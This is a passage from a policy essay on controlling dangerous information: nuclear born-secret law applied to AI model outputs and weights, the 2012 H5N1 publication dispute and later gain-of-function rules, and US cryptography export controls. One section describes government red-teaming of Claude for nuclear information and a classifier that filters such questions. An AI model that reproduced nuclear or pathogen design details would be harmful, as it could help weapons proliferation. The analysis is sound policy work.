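
Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had an advantage over the Manhattan Project scientists, because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research. But the experiment shows that a small, able team could produce a credible design from public literature in the 1960s, and it supports Warren's point that skill is the scarce ingredient. A predictor that supplied this skill would make such design work easier for everyone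 who could use it.

The born-secret rule applied to the experimenters from the first day, so they needed Q clearances to possess whatever they might invent. National Security Archive staff found that when the Department of Energy released the reports decades later, its reviewers had blacked out even the list of public sources the physicists had read. This is another case in which a selection of public information is itself secret, because the list would show a reader which of the many available sources are useful.

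John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had less support when he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton blog post on nuclear law and AI, write that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips argued that if an average or below-average student could do this, almost any intelligent person could. One student is too little evidence for that conclusion. The Livermore experiment is better evidence because its managers controlled what the participants learned and weapon designers judged the result. But secrecy did not stop Phillips from making his point, because news of the design was enough.

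The born-secret rule has worked more smoothly on a business. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers, called SILEX, and in 1996 licensed it to USEC, an American enrichment company. In June 2001 the Department of Energy classified some of this information as Restricted Data, the only known case in which it has classified private technology under the Atomic Energy Act. The technology did not come from library research, but the case shows how the government can apply the rule to private findings when the owner cooperates. The American and Australian governments already had an agreement about the technology. The company needed American partners and customers, so it had a lot to lose by publishing, while the magazine had wanted nothing from the government except to be free to publish.

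Officials made the SILEX decision at least five years after the company had a process it could license. A predictor's answers could spread widely in that time.

### Could a model's output be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson apply these precedents to AI. The *Progressive* injunction suggests that the Atomic Energy Act can cover a new synthesis of public facts. A model that gives instructions for building a nuclear weapon may therefore be communicating Restricted Data, even if it learned only from public text. They think there is "a high chance" that this would violate the law. The government could subpoena the developer to examine suspicious outputs and could ask a court for an injunction, as it did in 1979.

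They distinguish closed models from open ones. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, on its own computers and can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs are born secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and remove the filters, and publication can't be undone. They argue that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves, or the part that holds the secrets, may be born secret from the moment training put the information there.

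Releasing weights openly differs in practice from keeping them on a server behind a filter, but that difference does not fit the statute well. Whether something is Restricted Data depends on its subject, and a document does not stop being secret because its owner keeps it in a safe. If nuclear information in a set of open weights makes them Restricted Data, identical weights on a company's server should be Restricted Data too. A filter makes the company less likely to communicate the secret, but that is a separate question from whether the weights are Restricted Data. Taken strictly, this reasoning would leave the company's staff in unauthorised possession of a nuclear secret, even if none of them had read it.

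It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a secret. If a model has memorised a leaked document, the comparison with a printed copy is fair. But a model that is good at physics might derive the design afresh each time someone asks, as Dobson and Selden did. Then the weights hold the secret only in the sense that a good physicist's brain does, and nobody proposes to classify a physicist's ability to work out a design. Zhang and Henderson recognise part of this difficulty. They want the government to test both open models that contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research, but they don't say when a synthesis by the second kind becomes classified.

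A predictor belongs mostly to the second kind, because an accurate one would assign high probabilities to correct designs even if its training data contained no documents describing them.

### Who communicates, and who has reason to believe?

The criminal provision applies to someone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data. A court cannot convict a model, so it would have to find a person or company responsible for the text. The company running a chatbot is the obvious candidate, since its computers send the answer to the user, but its lawyers would argue that no one there wrote, chose or read the text. The user who asked for the text is mainly a recipient unless they show it to someone else. An open-weight developer distributes a model file, and someone else later uses it to produce the forbidden text on another computer.

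The laboratory in our example is an even harder case. Suppose Congress extended the born-secret rule to agent designs. The laboratory runs the predictor itself, so the recipe could appear in its log overnight without anyone having communicated it. If an engineer read it in the morning and mentioned it to a colleague, that conversation would be the first disclosure. The finding would be secret under the rule before the laboratory had any practical chance to find that out.

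Mark and Scher consider the same question as a matter of free speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects text from language models as the product of a tool, though not necessarily as the model's own speech. This view fits the nuclear problem reasonably well because it focuses on the people who use the tool and what they know.

The case against developers is weakest on knowledge. A developer who means no harm is guilty only if it has "reason to believe" that someone will misuse the data. Zhang and Henderson argue that AI companies have met this condition themselves by warning publicly that their models might soon help people build nuclear and other weapons. They also read Warren as inferring the magazine's state of mind from how harmful the article was. If a court did the same with a model's output, the developer's ignorance of that output would be no defence.

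Warren's findings support a narrower reading. Officials telephoned the editors on 1 March 1979, and met them the next day, to tell them that their article contained Restricted Data and would help foreign countries. The editors therefore had a warning about a specific text before the hearing. An AI company's general statement that future models might be dangerous is much less specific. The company can make it without knowing which answer is dangerous, or whether a plausible-looking answer is correct.

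The company usually cannot find out by itself either, because the no-comment rule stops the people who know from telling it. Once officials test a model and report a problem, the company has roughly the same notice that the magazine had. It can then filter a closed model, but the notice comes too late if it has already published the weights.

Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on "downstream interventions". This seems right for bomb designs, because three physicists worked one out without any such model, and inspectors can still guard plutonium and enriched uranium. Their argument is weaker for enrichment methods like SILEX, which are themselves a way to produce the material, and weaker still for AI agents, because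 the chips they need are much harder to control than plutonium.

### What the nuclear agency and the companies have done

In practice, the government and the companies have mostly avoided these legal questions by cooperating. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the company believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Testing there lets cleared specialists ask sensitive questions and judge the answers while keeping both on a government system. That October, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* ordered a wider programme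 of rapid, systematic tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about subjects such as power and medicine. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. The agency's specialists wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with the company's engineers, who could then build the classifier without learning the secrets it protects. OpenAI also agreed with the national laboratories that year that its researchers with security clearances would advise on the safety of using its models in nuclear security work.

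These arrangements depend on companies that run closed models and want to help. Zhang and Henderson note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for the many smaller developers who will reach the same capabilities. Open models are the bigger gap. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes them, so American and Chinese open models can reach the US market without a prior independent check. Zhang and Henderson consider a nuclear secret in an open model the most urgent case.

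A filter for agent designs would also be harder to write. The nuclear agency could list warning signs because it knows from decades of tested designs which answers are right. No agency has a comparable collection for agents, and the laboratory's predictor might be the first to identify a design that works.

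## What happened to the 2012 bird flu papers?

Nuclear officials could rely on a secrecy statute, but no comparable law covers research on dangerous viruses. So when US officials decided in 2011 that two papers on H5N1 bird flu revealed too much, they could only ask the scientists and journals to leave out some details. The scientists reluctantly agreed, and the journals held the papers back. Four months later the government dropped its request, partly because nobody had found a way to get the omitted details to the people who needed them.

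H5N1 spreads easily among birds but seldom from one person to another. People who catch it, nearly always from poultry, often die. The World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Health officials feared that the virus would change to spread easily between people and still be as deadly, but they did not know whether it could.

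### Two papers and one request

In 2006 a panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made this question a priority. The NIH then paid for several projects, including those led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Working separately and with different methods, both groups made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. Keeping the finding secret therefore meant persuading groups on two continents.

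Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted one to the British journal *Nature*. The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that first met in 2005.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature* in May 2012, describes the board's review. On 12 October, eight members began receiving packages by courier, with instructions to destroy the contents after reading them. The other voting members soon joined the review, bringing the total to 22. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods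 and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December.

The board had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, worried at first that one restriction would lead to others, but he came to think the experiments were too easy to repeat and did not want to "put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, supported the research but stressed that publication was irreversible: "You can't unring a bell." Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article.

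The board wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, without anyone outside an approved group learning how to make it do so. But other scientists would have learned even from a redacted paper that the experiment works, which is the kind of head start the Livermore physicists had.

Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said the plan had been "universally panned" by the investigators, by the people who would not get the data, and by a government that could not find a way to carry it out. David Fidler, a professor of international law, described the government's embarrassment: "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it."

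### A moratorium and a meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in experiments on how modified H5N1 spreads. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. US agencies that conducted or funded such work said they would also observe the pause. Some experts compared it to the 1970s moratorium on genetic engineering, which gave biologists time to agree on safety rules. The flu researchers never reached a similar consensus, and the pause did not settle what to do with the results that two groups already had.

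The WHO warned in a 30 December statement, listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that the research could undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, an international agreement reached earlier that year. Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and in return share in the benefits of research on them. Indonesia, for example, had a serious H5N1 problem and many poultry farmers facing ruin. It might have less reason to keep supplying samples if American officials withheld results from its scientists.

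On 16 and 17 February the WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by academic flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their work would help scientists monitor wild viruses and develop vaccines. They also explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood before. The group recommended publishing both papers in full, along with a plan for explaining the research to the public. It had considered giving restricted details to legitimate recipients but saw legal complications in international agreements and national laws.

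### The second vote

The NIH asked the authors for revised manuscripts and convened the board in Bethesda, Maryland, on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revisions in silence for two hours, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. They then voted on each paper separately.

| | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 advice | Publish conclusions, withhold methods | Publish conclusions, withhold methods |
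| March 2012 vote | Unanimous for publication in full | 12 to 6 for publishing data, methods and conclusions, after revisions |
| Appeared in | *Nature*, online on 2 May 2012 | *Science*, 22 June 2012 |

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought the viruses in the papers did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. It also cites new evidence suggesting that knowing specific mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses, judge the risk from circulating strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Withholding the results could also damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

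The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling", because the modified virus seemed as dangerous as its natural parent. They were less worried about Kawaoka's, which used less harmful strains. They also doubted the public health benefits, because wild viruses might evolve by a different route and monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

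Kawaoka had similarly argued that it was more important to look for dangerous traits in wild viruses than for particular genetic changes. That supports the research but weakens the case for publishing every detail. The argument from cooperation seems stronger, because countries that supplied the samples could resent being shut out even if the list of mutations turned out to be of little use to them.

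The board said it favoured open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a "significant and near-term risk", or no benefit could justify the possible harm. By this test, the laboratory's recipe for an agent might well be too dangerous to publish, while the regularity could probably be published. But the test leaves a lot to judgment. NIH's *Berns Global Engagement WG Update*, a set of slides from the board's later work, notes that reviewers would have to decide what "near-term" means. It also suggests that delaying publication may be appropriate when countermeasures are missing or inadequate. The laboratory's warning includes a fix, so a short delay while companies install it could make sense.

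### Was the second meeting slanted?

About two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a letter in which Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), from the news service of a research centre Osterholm directs, also quotes his complaint that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". Fouchier had described a further, unpublished result at the meeting, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same problems. The board's report asked Fouchier to leave out additional information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly dangerous and airborne. "Publication in full" therefore meant publishing the revised manuscript, not everything the board had heard.

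660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board's work, rejected Osterholm's complaints, and that the agency publicly denied steering the decision. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also voted no, said there was too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed, and he thought none of it made Fouchier's virus look less dangerous.

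There was also a conflict of interest. The NIH had paid for the experiments, managed the board, and funded the research of many board members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted he had thought about the risk of voting against a funder. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute involved, called the idea of revenge "preposterous".

Imperiale also gave a simpler explanation for the reversal in an NPR report, GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). In the autumn, officials had led the board to believe that they could share the details with people who needed them. In March they told it that "various legal and security impediments" prevented this. The board could now recommend only publishing everything or publishing nothing. The 12 to 6 vote is therefore poor evidence that the board had decided its original advice was wrong. Keim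 and several other members still preferred controlled access after the vote, and even those who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus might be.

On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that the government accepted the new advice.

### Why limited distribution failed

The board could only advise the government, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, could only advise the journals. In 2005 the department had failed to persuade a journal not to print a paper on botulinum toxin. *Nature* stressed that its delay was voluntary. It commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publication, and its editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to any paper in future. The editors of *Science* were more sympathetic and supported an international system for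 sharing such details with those who needed to know.

The research was not classified either. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic research should circulate freely, and the government should classify them in the rare cases where it must restrict them. Classifying the bird flu research would have been difficult, because the ordinary classification rules exempt basic research not clearly related to national security and Fouchier's group was in the Netherlands. It would also have kept the details from the flu experts in Asia and elsewhere who most needed them, because they had no American clearances.

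Limited distribution was meant to fill the gap between secrecy and publication, but officials would have had to build it from nothing. The Congressional Research Service lists what they would have needed:

- criteria for deciding which findings to restrict
- an organisation to store the details and control access
- a way to vet scientists, including those who enter the field later
- penalties for passing the details on, whether in conversation or in a later paper
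- arrangements for sharing across borders that fit each country's laws and treaties

The service thought that enough federal investment might overcome these problems. The government already registers scientists who want to work with certain dangerous pathogens, and it could have adapted that system to control access to information. But this would have taken time, and two journals were waiting to publish the papers.

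Collins told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries, together with export rules, made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. A health ministry that received the methods would hold them as a government record, and anyone might then be entitled to request a copy. These laws commonly exempt official secrets, but the flu methods were not official secrets.

The strangest problem came from export controls, which also governed encryption and which restrict sending certain goods and information abroad. The US rules cover dangerous pathogens and technical information about them. "Fundamental research" is exempt if scientists ordinarily publish and broadly share it. The Congressional Research Service explains that research loses this exemption if the government requires prepublication review for national security reasons. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel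 on export controls and science, told NPR that the exemption also ends if researchers agree to limit access for any other reason.

When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to withhold their methods, they became subject to export controls and could no longer discuss the work freely with colleagues overseas. Even telling a foreign scientist in an American laboratory about it could count as a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. For the board's March meeting, officials needed American and Dutch licences before international experts could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

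Export rules could discourage a laboratory from handling its warning responsibly in the same way. If the rules covered agent designs, a laboratory that published the fault and the repair together might not need a licence. If it told only the companies running the design, it might need one for each foreign company it told.

In March the board, including the dissenters, repeated its call for a way to give controlled access to sensitive findings. Scientists have since proposed tiers of access for hazardous biological data used in AI, but the US government's current policy on dangerous biological research does not set up such a system for findings.

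### The Dutch licence

The Dutch government could stop Fouchier from sending his paper abroad, so it had more power over the papers than the American government that paid for them. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier had already needed a licence to show the details to the experts in Geneva.

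The Dutch export restrictions applied before publication. Fouchier told NPR that *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish the manuscript as soon as it received it. The Dutch government therefore had to control its submission. After the American board changed its mind, US export restrictions on the work ended, but the Dutch ones did not, and Fouchier's revised paper stayed in Rotterdam.

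Fouchier believed that the work fell under the exemption for "basic scientific research" and said in mid-April that he planned to submit the paper without a permit. A Dutch official told *Nature* that submitting without one could bring up to six years in prison. Fouchier then applied for the permit but still disputed that he needed one, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study*. Officials held a closed meeting with experts in The Hague on 23 April, and four days later Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted the permit.

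Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government and rejected the claim that the work was exempt as basic research. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside because the centre had received its licence and no longer had a stake in the outcome. As in the *Progressive* case, the courts never finally decided whether the government could require an author to get permission.

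The licence requirement delayed Fouchier's paper by several weeks at most, but it shows how export law can work as prepublication review. A government only has to require permission to send information across a border, and almost any scientific paper is sent across one. It does not need to own the research, classify it or confront a publisher.

### Review at the last minute

Relman said that nobody on the board wanted to discuss such issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". Several earlier chances to discuss them had passed. A National Academies panel had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and Keim thought the flu projects fell into at least two of them. The NIH panel that made the research a priority in 2006 paid close attention to containing the virus in the laboratory, but according to one member the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".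 In 2007 the board itself recommended that institutions look for such risks when projects begin, but scientists resisted the extra work and the government did little to act on the recommendation. The NIH learned that the results were dual-use only when the authors submitted their papers.

By then it was too late to change the experiments, and the only decision left was about the text. Fouchier had spoken about the experiments at a conference, and an unknown number of colleagues had heard some of the details. If officials had reviewed the projects before funding them, they could have asked for different experiments, agreed with the researchers on who would see the results, and obtained the export licences in advance. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who welcomed earlier review, thought it would also be fairer to the scientists, because they would not learn after years of work that they might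 be unable to publish.

Early review can't catch everything. In 2001, scientists working on pest control accidentally found a way to defeat the mousepox vaccine, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Nothing in their proposal would have alerted a reviewer to the possibility of this result.

Reviewing a question before the predictor answers it is the equivalent of reviewing a proposal. The laboratory's recipe is unusually well suited to this kind of review, because the question contains the whole specification, and a reviewer could read it and stop the question before the predictor scored the recipe. However, reviewers might not be able to read each day's questions in time.

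### From the 2012 rules to the 2024 framework

The US government released its first policy on such research during the board's March meeting. The policy concerned "dual-use research of concern", life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, wide-ranging harm. Agencies had to check the projects they funded for seven types of experiment on a list of pathogens and toxins, and to plan how to reduce the risks. If those plans were not enough, agencies could classify the research, stop funding it, or ask authors to redact their papers voluntarily.

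The NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins, and judged 10 of them to be of concern. Seven of the 10 involved influenza. The Congressional Research Service warned that officials who spend most of their time on harmless projects may start to expect every project to be harmless, and miss the exceptions. Keim also objected that the policy did not require review by anyone without an interest in the research.

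Later policies extended the review to institutions and then concentrated on the most dangerous experiments.

| Date | What the US government did | Point of control |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Required agencies to check projects they fund | During funding |
| September 2014 | Required research institutions to check their own projects as well | During the research |
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Before funding |
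| 2017 | Issued guidance on enhanced pandemic pathogens; ended the pause that December | Before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined the earlier policies and covered more pathogens, from May 2025 | Before funding and during the research |
| May 2025 | Ordered a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function" research it funds, and a new policy | Immediate halt |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for that research | Before funding |

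Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread between mammals. The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories with anthrax and other pathogens, and reflected a growing concern that a modified virus might escape. Blocking publication of a dangerous paper doesn't reduce that risk, so the debate moved from whether scientists should publish the experiments to whether they should do them at all.

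### The position in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies.

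The new policy drops the list of pathogens and covers any biological agent. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. Federal agencies may not fund such research. If a project might fall within the definition, a new independent body reviews it before funding, normally within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. If funded research turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to do so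 can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Many scientists find this far from clear, although a government summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls it "a single, clear standard". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. The article adds that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to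 issue detailed guidance, and the NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist.

Someone who proposed the H5N1 experiments today would probably not get federal money for them. But if a private company or a foreign laboratory did the work without US funds and submitted a paper, officials would have little more power over it than they had in 2011. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and only suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. It also leaves export law unchanged, so research could again lose its exemption as fundamental research if an agency made publication restrictions a condition of a grant.

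The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation on a government list of concerns is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. This line is reasonable for biology, where a design is harmless until someone with a laboratory and the right skills turns it into a virus. But building an AI agent is itself computational work, so a funding rule that exempted computation would exempt both the recipe for an agent and the agent built from it.

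## How did export controls on cryptography work, and why were they relaxed?

Encryption is a closer comparison for agent-building than virology is, because the product that worries officials is itself information. A reader can get an encryption program by typing its code from a book into a computer. Even so, the US government controlled encryption much as it controlled weapons for about 50 years.

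Until the 1970s, governments and armies did almost all the work in cryptography, the science of secret writing. Then IBM developed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and university researchers developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. This work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) writes that the agency feared foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, notice that their existing ones were weak, or find a way into American codes. Some American encoding machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and published research could make them obsolete early.

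### Secrecy orders on inventions

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society to which he belonged, warning that presenting certain cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society went ahead with the symposium, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to make sure that their universities would defend them. The government took no action, and Admiral B. R. Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

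The government did act when inventors applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It did not say why, how long the secrecy would last, or whether he could appeal.

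Carl Nicolai, one of a group of engineers in Seattle, had invented an inexpensive voice scrambler, and NSA specialists disagreed about whether to keep it secret. Two directorates saw no need for secrecy, according to an agency history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, noted that the device used "well-known, open-source techniques" and thought it was too late to stop them from spreading. Inman asked for a secrecy order anyway, choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to another passage in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle group's in October.

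Both orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the procedure described in USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must impose an order and withhold the patent if the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security. One type of order mainly prevents disclosures that would break export law, and lets the inventor file in certain other countries. A second applies the ordinary rules for classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor may petition to disclose the invention or end the order, but the Patent Office sends the petition to the defence agency to decide.

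The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but only two came from the NSA. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of the system, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025 and mentions 18 "John Doe" orders that year, which apply to private inventors who had no government support. FAS considers such orders vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but when it reported the 2013 figures, it knew of nobody who had brought one.

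These orders apply only to patent applications, so a laboratory can avoid them by keeping its method for building an agent a trade secret.

### Sending papers to the NSA first

Academic cryptographers often relied on grants from the National Science Foundation. From 1977 the foundation let the NSA comment on their proposals, but would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that openly publishing the probable results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. Adleman and Rivest were two of the three inventors of RSA, a leading public-key system.

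The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected that this condition conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT negotiated different wording.

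Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up a nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory prepublication review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that the NSA invite authors to send the agency a copy when they submitted a paper to a journal. The agency would return papers promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the result.

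Davida was the only member of the group to oppose the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two of them affected national security and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical advance, might slip through. The physicists' voluntary censorship had failed in this way in 1940, when the Berkeley paper on neptunium appeared in print.

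Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who mostly worked together and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography itself, so it could tell which papers mattered. By contrast, the laboratory's predictor gives 100 answers about every 14 minutes, and no agency has comparable experience with AI agents.

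### Encryption as a munition

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the attempt to control research a "dramatic failure". Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and opposed the controls. According to the paper, the government wanted the same "born classified" power over cryptography that the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear information. When it could not get this power, it focused on keeping strong encryption out of products.

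The United States controlled cryptography exports through two branches of export law. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, such as aircraft and copying machines, and considered whether foreign buyers could get them elsewhere. The State Department licensed munitions under much stricter rules. Grimmett (2001) explains in *Encryption Export Controls*, a legal survey for Congress, that nearly all encryption was originally on the munitions list. A company needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. The NSA advised on the decisions, and courts could not review whether an item belonged on the list.

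Americans could use any encryption at home, but the controls still limited what they could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore put weak encryption, or none, into everything they sold.

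Officials decided which products could be exported mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the government agreed to give quick approval to products that used either of two approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. DES used a 56-bit key, which would have taken the same computer about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

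The 40-bit limit satisfied neither companies nor the NSA. Encryption that weak could not protect a company's plans or personnel records, but it would still have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify a message worth recording.

| Date | What the government allowed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for keys of up to 40 bits with approved algorithms |
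| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys for two years, if the company promised to develop "key recovery", which lets a third party unlock messages |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to most countries after one review, with no such promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most non-government customers after one review |
| October 2000 | Easier exports to 23 countries, including the European Union, for government customers as well |

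In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move changed less than it seemed to, because the licensing staff moved too, the Justice Department gained a vote on policy, and encryption did not get the usual exemption for goods that foreigners could buy elsewhere. Clinton's order said that officials had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it conveyed.

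That claim was hard to reconcile with how the rules treated books. Programmers write source code, the readable text of a program, and another program translates it into object code that a computer can run. Under the Commerce rules, anyone could export encryption source code on paper, although officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. But sending the same text abroad on a floppy disk required a licence, and posting it on the internet also counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

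Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, tested this distinction. Federal prosecutors investigated him after someone reportedly sent the program overseas over the internet. MIT Press then published the source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners, and the government did not object. Prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason, though Diffie and Landau suspect the book influenced the decision.

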